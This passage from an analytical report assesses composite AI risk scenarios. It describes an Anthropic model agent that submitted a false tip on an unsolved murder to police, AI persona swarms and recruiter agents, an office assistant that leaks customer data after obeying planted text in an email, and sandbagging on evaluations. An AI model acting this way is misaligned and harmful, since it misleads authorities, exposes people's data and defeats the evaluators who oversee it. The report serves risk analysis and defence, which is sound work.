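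Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Using an offline copy of the web would have kept this form and all others from reaching the real web.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it nine days later, on 7 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They could not have shortened it themselves, because an anonymous tip form can't show that the sender is a machine.

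The police system had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Officials didn't explain why. If the blank contact fields were the reason, a model might have got the tip through by inventing a name and number. Until someone finds out why the system flagged this tip, the police can't count on it to catch the next one.

Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible and matters for how the company trains its next model, but a detective would have had to spend the same hours on the tip whatever the reason for it. One false tip does little harm, but Corrons describes a hypothetical attack in which agents send people so many plausible requests that they start approving them without looking. A tip line would be an easy target for this, though Corrons cites no case of such an attack.

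### Coordinated AI personas

The agents described so far acted alone, and an attentive person could deal with each of them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe how one political operator could use thousands of agents together. Each would control a persona with a lasting identity and a memory of past conversations. With little human supervision, the personas would pursue a common goal, vary their tone and wording so that they didn't look alike, and adjust to how people responded.

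Older bot networks mostly repeat themselves, which helps platforms catch them. Personas that differ from one another and hold real conversations would be harder to spot. Schroeder and colleagues stress the danger of a false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so a few hundred personas posing as independent neighbours could shift a local debate even if none of them made a good argument. The swarm could also harass opponents, or fill the web with text that later models would learn from. The researchers propose continuous detection of coordinated behaviour, stronger proof that accounts belong to people, and an international observatory to share evidence.

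The argument combines abilities that exist separately, as a warning about where they lead. One part has experimental support. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment that gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake upvote. Those comments ended up with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. One false signal can evidently influence a crowd, though getting people to rate a comment highly is very different from changing how they vote in an election.

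### Agents as extremist recruiters

Yeo (2026), a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, applies similar reasoning to terrorism in *When AI Agents Recruit*, starting with how human recruiters work. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, won followers on Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016 through an informal, personal style, and reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in a 2016 attack on a bar. This kind of recruiting has always been slow because one person can maintain only a limited number of friendships.

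Yeo fears "agentic proselytisers" that would remove that limit. An agent would find vulnerable people, approach them through an invented persona, keep up the conversation and draw them into private groups, while the human recruiter planned. Extremists have already used AI for simpler tasks. A media outlet that supports Islamic State appears to have used AI in 2023 to transcribe and translate an announcement, and the group has used AI-generated newsreaders in several languages. Platforms share digital fingerprints of known propaganda so that they can remove copies quickly, but AI tools can produce many slight variations that don't match.

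The later steps are conjecture. Yeo states that there is no evidence so far that anyone has used chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way. In the nearest cases, people sought out a chatbot themselves. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that encouraged him, and Singapore detained two teenagers in 2024 who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots reinforced beliefs that these people already held. The cases are therefore weak evidence that an AI agent could find and recruit strangers, but they suggest that one could deepen a commitment that someone else had started.

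Yeo would block first contact by having governments ban AI agents from approaching people unasked, even for harmless purposes, and having platforms tie each account to a human being. The ban would restrain law-abiding companies, including one whose AI office assistant writes to possible customers, more than it would restrain terrorists. Verifying who is behind each account would hinder both, but it would also expose dissidents and others with good reason to stay anonymous.

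### What persuasion experiments measured

Both arguments depend on AI systems being able to change people's minds, and experiments support this up to a point. For a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. When it argued for Kamala Harris, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

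Yeo and others worry especially about messages tailored to the individual. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring made the models only slightly more persuasive. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, helped much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiment tailored arguments within a single conversation, so it didn't test a persona that befriends someone over months, the way Wanndy did.

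Participants in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas people on a platform can scroll past. University of Zurich researchers came closer to real conditions by secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users reward anyone who changes their mind. In their draft results, the AI changed users' minds at three to six times the human rate. The researchers dropped plans to publish after users and the forum's moderators protested, so this figure has had less scrutiny than the others. People also visit that forum to have their views challenged, which most voters don't seek out.

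The number of minds that a campaign changes through conversation is roughly

people contacted × share who talk at length × share who change their minds

In an invented example, a swarm contacts a million people, 1 per cent of them talk to it at length, and 2 per cent of those change their vote, for a gain of 200 votes. If 20 per cent talk at length, the gain is 4,000. Agents can certainly raise the number of people contacted, and the experiments give some idea of how many people change their vote after a long conversation. However, none of the experiments measured how many strangers would hold a long conversation with an unknown account, and the result depends heavily on that number. The calculation also leaves out false consensus, which can influence people who never reply.

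Past campaigns are a reason for caution about the total effect. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian accounts that posted on Twitter during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users, most of them strong Republicans, received 70 per cent of the exposure, and the study found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This shows that a campaign can reach millions of people without measurably changing their views, though the result may not carry over to a swarm of AI accounts, because the Russian accounts couldn't converse with thousands of people at once.

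The evidence is therefore strongest for harm to the people who run agents and to the individuals and offices those agents deal with. Claims that swarms will swing elections or recruit extremists in large numbers remain untested. Platforms could test part of these claims without deceiving anyone about politics, for example by measuring how often users reply to an unfamiliar account openly labeled as an AI. Accounts that hide this would probably get more replies, so the measured rate would be a lower limit for them.

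## Judging whether a combination is plausible

No company or government can study every composite scenario in depth, so analysts have to decide which ones have enough evidence to justify the work. Criminals have directed AI agents against companies, and an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that nobody had told it to attack, but nobody has shown that agents can recruit extremists in large numbers.

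### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is *possible* if nothing in logic or nature rules it out, which is a very low standard. For example, an assistant with no access to any files could in principle invent a list of names that happened to match a company's customer list. A scenario is *probable* if it is likely to happen. Plausibility requires more than possibility but less than probability. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek et al., 2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if enough evidence supports it to make it "occurrable". A house fire is plausible even though most houses never burn down, and people buy insurance because they know how fires start and have seen burnt houses.

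Plausibility also differs from low probability, because a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An analyst might give two scenarios the same 1 per cent chance each year, basing one figure on 10,000 recorded cases and the other on a guess about a system that nobody has built.

Planners have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Millett (2009) reviews both sides in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*. Some argue that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, because scenarios are meant to get them away from extrapolating trends. The oil company Shell, a pioneer of scenario planning, avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they assume a complete list of outcomes. Others accept probabilities as statements of belief that openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement.

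Treating scenarios as equally likely may work for the three or four that a planning team has written with care, but it doesn't work for a grid. Half of the 126 consistent combinations in the company's grid have a leak that takes weeks to detect. If the analyst splits "weeks" into "two weeks" and "six weeks", the grid has 189 consistent combinations, and two-thirds of them have slow detection. Slow detection would then seem more likely only because the analyst had described it in more detail.

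Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, suggest combining plausibility and probability instead of choosing between them. One sensible way to do this in risk work is to select scenarios for analysis by plausibility, then rank them by probability.

Assessing a scenario set in the future means judging both how plausible its imagined world is and what is plausible within that world. The philosopher Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared" in *(Im)Plausibility2*. The polycrisis argument needs both judgements because Bales assumes several conditions, such as a world that no single actor dominates, then asks what could go wrong under them. A reader might find every step convincing and still doubt those assumptions, so an analyst should record the two judgements separately.

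### The reasonable worst case

The British government makes such choices for the whole country. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks. For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

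For the company, a single leaked list would be a typical case. The reasonable worst case might be several weeks of leaks that expose every customer. The analyst could leave out an extreme version in which a fire at the office also destroys the backups that month.

Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years, but use two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks because those can change much faster. The Cabinet Office introduced the longer period in the 2023 register because it judged that officials could assess non-malicious risks with confidence that far ahead. Officials then place each risk in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent.

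A composite scenario such as the office leak can be both malicious and accidental, which makes it hard to choose the period over which to assess its likelihood. If a scenario has a 0.3 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance over two years is about 0.6 per cent, which is in the second-lowest band. Over five years it is about 1.5 per cent, which is one band higher, even though the annual chance is the same.

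Composite scenarios could also meet the criteria for leaving out a risk. According to an earlier description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials could omit a risk if its worst case had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. (The document gives this as 0.00001 per cent, but 1 in 100,000 is 0.001 per cent.) They could also omit a risk if its impact was similar to that of a more likely risk, if its description was too specific to assess, or if there was too little evidence.

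These are reasonable ways to keep a register short, but they can exclude composite scenarios, which are specific because they have several conditions, and often nobody has studied the combination. Omitting a scenario for lack of evidence can make an unknown risk look like a small one. An analyst who has to omit such scenarios can at least list them separately, with the reason for each omission.

The government looks for combinations of risks, and its 2026 register lists eight linked scenarios alongside 87 standalone risks. In a written answer to Parliament, *National Security* (Jarvis, 2026), a Cabinet Office minister said that policymakers are encouraged to identify linked and compounding risks at every update. Officials must also show how slow-moving risks, which the government says include AI, make sudden events worse.

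Even so, the relevant material is spread across several documents. The national register includes a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI are in a separate AI risk register, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), another answer from the same minister. Someone assessing an AI error that contributes to a nuclear miscalculation would need to combine material from both registers.

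### Seven tests

An analyst can put seven questions to a combination, starting with those that save the most work.

1. **Do the elements fit together?** The consistency check answers this. A contradiction ends the inquiry, whereas a poor answer to a later question only lowers the scenario's priority.
2. **Has anyone shown that each link works?** A laboratory test counts, but the analyst should note its conditions. Touzet and colleagues warn that watching a model in a laboratory is unlikely to settle how it will behave elsewhere.
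3. **Has any pair of elements occurred together before?** An experimenter can put two elements together on purpose. An incident shows that ordinary circumstances can do so too.
4. **What would lead a deployer to create the conditions?** Saving money or time is a believable reason. A scenario is weaker if a deployer has to ignore a known danger for no benefit.
5. **Which barriers must fail?** The analyst lists them and checks whether one fault could disable several.
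6. **Would the existing hazard do the same damage without AI?** Bales points out that accidents already happen, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more harm than the systems it replaces. It could do so by making more mistakes at a lower price, or by making fewer mistakes with larger consequences.
7. **How many deployments are exposed?** A failure that is rare in one office can be common across a country.

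The early-warning system is a useful comparison to the office assistant. In this scenario, a nuclear-armed state uses AI to summarise data from its satellites and radar. The satellites raise a false alarm, as in the Petrov case, but the AI summary leaves out how few missiles they reported. The commander, who has come to trust the system, orders a strike.

| Test | Office assistant | Early-warning system |
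|---|---|---|
| Elements fit together | Yes | Yes |
| Links shown to work | Yes, though some recent models have resisted every attack in a test | In part. Nobody has shown that an AI summary would mislead a real commander |
| Pairs that have occurred | Hostile text and agents that obey it, in tests of real products | A wrong automatic classification and a crew trained to trust it, in the Patriot case |
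| Deployer's reason | Saves a clerk's time | Saves minutes in a crisis |
| Barriers that must fail | The mail filter and the model's own resistance | The other sensors, the officers' doubts and the rules for authorising a launch |
| Same damage without AI | No, because a clerk would have deleted the message | Unclear, because false alarms happen anyway |
| Deployments exposed | Perhaps thousands of firms | At most nine states |

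The two scenarios are about equally consistent internally, and the deployer's motives are about equally plausible in both. They differ first in the evidence for their links. Testers have repeatedly made agents obey planted text, and a company could try it on its own assistant in an afternoon. The evidence for the nuclear scenario comes from older automation, people in other jobs and language models playing war games. Each supports part of the scenario, but the central step, in which an AI summary removes a trained officer's doubts, has not been tested directly.

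The barriers also differ. The leak needed only a filter to miss one message and a model to follow it, because nobody checked the replies. The nuclear scenario needs several people and sensors to fail within minutes. But if they all relied on the same AI summary, they would offer much less protection than the same number of independent checks.

The scenarios differ most in how the damage compares with what would have happened without AI. In the office scenario, the assistant clearly made things worse. In the nuclear scenario, it is unclear whether AI would raise or lower the danger, because it might also help officers recognise a false alarm. Working out whether AI adds to the danger is the hardest part of the analysis, so analysts can't simply assume that it does.

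Exposure matters because small chances add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 firms run such an assistant and nine states run such a warning system, and that each firm and each state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year. The firms would suffer ten leaks a year on average. If the states' risks were independent, the chance of a nuclear disaster would be 0.9 per cent in a given year. A planner who looked only five years ahead would put the chance at 4.4 per cent, but over 50 years it would reach 36 per cent.

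Both scenarios are therefore plausible, though for different reasons. The evidence for the leak is good enough that the company should add an approval step now. The nuclear scenario deserves study mainly because the harm would be so great. Bales similarly argues that high stakes justify exploring a scenario without decisive evidence for it. This is reasonable as long as the analyst says that the stakes are the reason for studying the scenario. Otherwise, readers may mistake the severity of the harm for evidence that it will happen.

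### When detail makes a story convincing

A well-written scenario can seem more likely than it is. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

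The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The forecasters made the same error about American oil consumption. They gave a 30 per cent fall in consumption a 0.22 per cent chance, and the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36 per cent chance.

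This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be *if* its cause occurred, and that this higher figure then influences their estimate of how likely both are to happen. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question was about the age of one man and the heart attack of another, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29 per cent made the error.

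In a short version of a composite scenario, an outsider obtains the customer list through the assistant. In a longer version, a dismissed supplier does so by hiding a sentence in an invoice during the summer holidays, while the only clerk who reads the alarms is away. The longer version includes a motive, an opportunity and an excuse for the missing alarm, and many readers will find it more convincing. But if it adds four details that would each be true in half of all such leaks, independently of one another, it is one-sixteenth as likely as the short version.

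The remedy is to state the bare outcome first and treat the detailed story as one way of reaching it, which can help people see the error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, most people chose to bet on a sequence of dice rolls rather than on a shorter sequence contained within it. The researchers then explained to a different group why the longer sequence could never win unless the shorter one did too, and 76 per cent accepted the argument. A similar explanation worked much less well for a problem that vividly described a person, so the writer of a dramatic scenario shouldn't rely on a warning in the introduction.

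Detail is still useful. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. The company needs to know about the clerk's holiday to arrange cover, but it shouldn't use the story to judge how often leaks happen.

### Missing branches and multiplied guesses

People also underestimate risks when nobody has shown them all the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. The full fault tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Students who saw it assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems".

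Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. They should have moved those failures into "all other problems", which would have raised it to about 47 in 100, but they raised it only to 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised the category only about half as much as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

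The office fault tree has six paths to a leak. If the analyst had forgotten that someone could tamper with the model itself, a manager would probably not have allowed for it under "other causes". Similarly, an analyst will usually give too low a probability to the extra line that Kaplan and Garrick added to cover all unlisted scenarios, especially when the rest of the list looks thorough.

Another way to underestimate a risk is to divide it into many steps and give each one a cautious probability. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how this can produce a low probability for almost any event, including ones that later happen. Suppose a leak needs eight steps, and the analyst gives each a 70 per cent chance because anything higher feels overconfident. Multiplying these gives the leak a 6 per cent chance. If the true chance of each step were 90 per cent, the leak would have a 43 per cent chance.

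In the best-known example, from the 2016 American election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50 per cent chance, which multiply to 1.6 per cent. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave 25 per cent, while prediction markets gave about 75. Each success was evidence that Trump would do well at the next stage, but the fixed 50 per cent ignored it. Trump's eventual victory doesn't prove the original figure wrong, because unlikely things do happen.

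Multiplication itself is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

When analysts multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps, errors come from the estimates they use, particularly when the steps depend on one another. The product also covers only one path to the outcome. If there are other paths, their probabilities need to be added, and an analyst who has focused on one path may not have looked for them.

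A long list of alternative routes can make an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that slightly high guesses for many separate routes can add up to a near certainty. If 20 independent routes each have a 1 per cent chance of leading to a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent. An analyst who guesses 3 per cent for each route and adds the guesses gets 60 per cent. Some of that error comes from the addition, which counts cases with two leaks twice, but most comes from the guesses being too high.

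An analyst can therefore push the result in either direction by choosing what to list. It helps to estimate the whole outcome directly before breaking it down, and then to look for the reason if the two estimates differ widely. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a leak at 20 per cent, but multiplying the probabilities of the eight steps gives 6 per cent. The breakdown may have missed a path or set the probability of one step too low, or a story that impressed the manager may have raised the first estimate.

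### Scenarios without precedent

These errors matter most when there are no past cases to correct them. Critics argue that scenarios about unprecedented AI disasters are stories that nothing could disprove. For example, the claim "an AI summary could one day help start a nuclear war" has no deadline, so no number of peaceful years would refute it. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from.

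Critics can also point to the 1970s debate about recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. Scientists raised the possible dangers themselves, and people praised them for their caution. Then the most frightening speculation got the most publicity, and many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The feared epidemics never came. (Laboratories also adopted safety rules, so this doesn't show that every fear was groundless.)

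Defenders reply that if people wait for a precedent, the first disaster will always surprise them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team keep writing detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the last group, while insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

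American insurers already do part of this. In 2024, under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb attack in Atlanta. This is good evidence that companies can estimate the cost of something that has never happened to them. But the government specified the attack and asked only about the damage, whereas the dispute over AI is mostly about likelihood.

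Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain pessimists too, because underwriters could give low probabilities to elaborate but implausible stories. But they want the stories to be rich in causes and detail, and much less detail misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart wouldn't solve this if the underwriters read the full story before making their estimates. One group could estimate the probability of the bare outcome while another estimated that of the detailed version, as in the Istanbul experiment. If the detailed version received the higher estimate, the organisers would know that the story had influenced the numbers.

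The critics are right about false precision. Nobody knows enough about an event with no precedent to put its probability at 3.7 per cent. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands instead, such as orders of magnitude, with a written record of the assumptions behind each. Others can then challenge those assumptions, although recording them doesn't make the estimate accurate.

The objection that these scenarios can't be disproved is weaker for composite ones, because people can test each link separately. Before July 2026, anyone could have tested whether AI agents look for ways to cheat on impossible tasks and whether they can exploit unknown software flaws, even though a sceptic could have dismissed a story in which agents stuck on a test broke into another company to look for the answers. A scenario writer should name such links and state in advance which results would count against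 the story.

Critics of a scenario should become less confident if links they called speculative turn out to work repeatedly in realistic tests, or if incidents match scenarios written beforehand. A match counts for less if the writer produced hundreds of scenarios and only one came true. Defenders of a scenario should become less confident if capable models fail at an essential link even when skilled testers try to make it work, or if many exposed systems run for years without harm.

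The last kind of evidence is far more informative about office assistants than about nuclear forces. If 10,000 assistants ran for a year without a leak, the true leak rate would probably be below 3 per 10,000 assistants a year, provided that the companies would have noticed a leak. Nine nuclear early-warning systems running for ten years without a disaster would provide only 90 system-years of evidence. Even if each system had a 3 per cent chance of disaster every year, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in that period.

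Experiments with trained officers would give both sides more evidence about the nuclear scenario. Researchers could show the officers simulated false alarms, with half the officers seeing only the raw sensor data and the other half also seeing an AI summary. If the officers with the summary caught at least as many false alarms as the others, the scenario's defenders would have to give up much of their account. If they caught clearly fewer, critics could no longer call the link between AI summaries and missed false alarms a guess.

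## Estimating likelihood when the steps depend on one another

Most composite scenarios require several barriers to fail, so analysts usually calculate a scenario's likelihood by estimating the chance of each failure and multiplying. The result can be badly wrong if the failures are related, as they often are.

### Three failures at one firm

The chain rule calculates the probability of a series of steps by multiplying the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Analysts can multiply the steps' ordinary failure rates instead only if the steps are independent.

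Suppose many firms run an assistant like the company's, but with three barriers: a mail filter, the vendor's protective settings, and a clerk who checks outgoing files. In any year, each barrier has a 10 per cent chance of failing when a planted message arrives. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of firms.

But the same managers choose the filter, the settings and the clerk's instructions. Suppose instead that one deployer in ten understands its system poorly and has a 55 per cent chance of each failure, while the rest have a 5 per cent chance. The average for each barrier is still

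0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

All three now fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 1.675%

That is almost 17 times as often. An auditor who measured each barrier separately across all the firms could not tell the two cases apart, because each barrier's failure rate would be 10 per cent in both.

The chain rule still works if the analyst uses conditional probabilities. Among firms where one barrier has failed, the chance that a second also fails is 32.5 per cent. Among firms where two have failed, the chance that the third also fails is about 51.5 per cent. Multiplying these by the 10 per cent chance that the first barrier fails gives the same 1.675 per cent.

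If all we know is that each of the three barriers fails at 10 per cent of firms, the share of firms where all three fail could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if the failures always coincided, and it could be zero if every firm with a weak filter had a careful clerk to make up for it. Independence is only one possibility within that range, so an analyst needs a reason to assume it.

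### From one firm to 10,000

Across 10,000 firms, the expected number of leaks a year is 10 if failures are independent and 167.5 with the shared cause. The 1,000 firms that understand their systems poorly would have about 166 of those 167.5 leaks, and the other 9,000 firms would have about one.

This changes which remedy looks best.

| Change | Expected leaks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 168 |
| Every firm halves the failure rate of its mail filter | 84 |
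| The 1,000 poorly informed firms learn to run their assistants as well as the rest | 1 |

An analyst who assumed the steps were independent would have expected the better filters to reduce the leaks from 10 to 5, and would have had no reason to look for the 1,000 firms.

Whether one firm's leak makes another's more likely doesn't change the expected number of leaks, but it does change how much the number varies from year to year. If firms leak independently, nearly every year will have between 140 and 195 leaks. If they all run the same model, a single attack might work on many of them at once. Nine years without a leak and a tenth with 1,675 would have the same average, but an insurer that had planned for 168 leaks a year might go bankrupt in the tenth.

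### Bayesian networks, copulas and Monte Carlo simulation

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. For the office, the analyst would draw a node for how well the deployer understands the system, with an arrow to each of the three failures.

The analyst can also reason backwards along the arrows, from effect to cause. Before anyone inspects a firm, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is poorly informed. If its filter fails, the chance rises to 55 per cent, and after a second failure to 93 per cent. This is why each failure makes the next more likely, and why a firm that finds one broken barrier should check the others the same day. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks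 to help decide how much AI-enabled cyber risk is too much.

Sometimes an analyst suspects that failures tend to happen together but can't identify the cause. A *copula* is a mathematical function that lets the analyst set how strongly the failures are linked without changing the probability of each one. In one common type, the Gaussian copula, all three barriers would fail together about 0.4 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.2, and about 1.6 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.5. The second result is close to the one for the poorly informed deployers, but an analyst couldn't learn from the copula that training them would help. The analyst also has to estimate the correlation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used Gaussian copulas to price bundles of loans, and many underestimated how often borrowers would default together.

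*Monte Carlo simulation* accounts for uncertainty in the input estimates. The analyst might think each barrier fails between 5 and 20 per cent of the time. A computer picks a random value for each barrier from that range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst gets a spread of results instead of one figure, and can use these to estimate, for example, the chance that losses exceed €1 million.

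The simulation doesn't correct a false assumption of independence. If the computer multiplies the three rates as though the failures were unrelated, its highest possible result is 20 per cent cubed, or 0.8 per cent. The true figure in the example is 1.675 per cent, more than twice that, so the analyst's range would look careful but exclude the right answer.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method that uses several of these tools. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

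1. **Choose the scenarios.** The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave about 560 combinations. They kept nine, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. **Build a model of each.** They split the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They used records of past attacks, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI, and a security expert reviewed each model.
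4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** They picked two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
5. **Estimate how AI changes each number.** Experts judged what an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task would do for an attacker.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation ran through a Bayesian network for each scenario.

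The expected damage in a year is the product of the four parts:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate each attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into stages from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting in and moving between machines. They then asked for the probability that each stage would succeed if the previous one had.

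Forecasters tend to report the most likely value of a quantity, which can be well below its average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, SaferAI fitted a curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thought a leak would most likely cost €40,000 but might cost anything from €10,000 to €250,000, the average would be €70,000. Multiplying only the most likely values would therefore understate the expected damage.

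### Who made the estimates, and what they found

SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group breaks into a small firm, steals its data and locks its files for ransom. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They did this twice, with a discussion in between.

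For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different security experts. One human expert then checked its figures for implausible ones. The researchers had tested this kind of review on the figures for risk without AI. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

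The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, because AI could already write personalized messages and gather information about victims. The estimates rose further with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single part of the formula explained the increases, since AI mainly brought in more attackers in some scenarios and mainly improved their chances of success or increased the damage in others.

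Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransom attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model predicted that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. The narrower ranges have nothing to do with attackers, so the fall may be partly an artefact of the method.

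The scenario with human experts allows a check on the language model's estimates. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results therefore come from a model whose estimates of risk could be much lower than the experts' in the only scenario where the two were compared. One expert also seems to have overlooked the figure for a quantity without AI, and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third as large.

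Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the results to compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Even these uses require the language model's estimates to be about equally cautious in every scenario, which nobody has checked. Developers have also released much more capable models since October 2025, so the estimates for "current" AI are out of date.

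There is little to compare these likelihood estimates with. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) model how AI might help attackers write worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. They note that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities could lead to harm.

### Where SaferAI assumes independence

SaferAI's researchers say they treat the parameters of their models as independent, and they list this as a limitation. The models still include some dependence. The probability of each stage assumes success at the previous one, and the benchmark score acts as a common cause, since a more capable AI system can raise many of the numbers at once. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from a single expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every parameter, those pessimistic estimates appear together in the same run.

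However, the models don't link the four parts of the formula directly, so they leave out the likelihood that an attack will attract more criminals if it succeeds more often. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 100 attackers make one attempt each and 1 per cent succeed. In the other, 300 attackers make one attempt each and 3 per cent succeed. Multiplying the averages, 200 attackers and 2 per cent, gives four successful attacks. But the two futures have one and nine successful attacks, an average of five. A copula could represent the link, but someone would have to estimate the link's strength, and SaferAI left copulas out to keep the models simple.

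The tests are a more serious common cause. If evaluators fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately does badly (called *sandbagging*), every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other parameter if they included it. They also gave no probability to unmodelled paths, which amounts to setting Kaplan and Garrick's extra line to zero.

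Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out the ones that push the estimates down.

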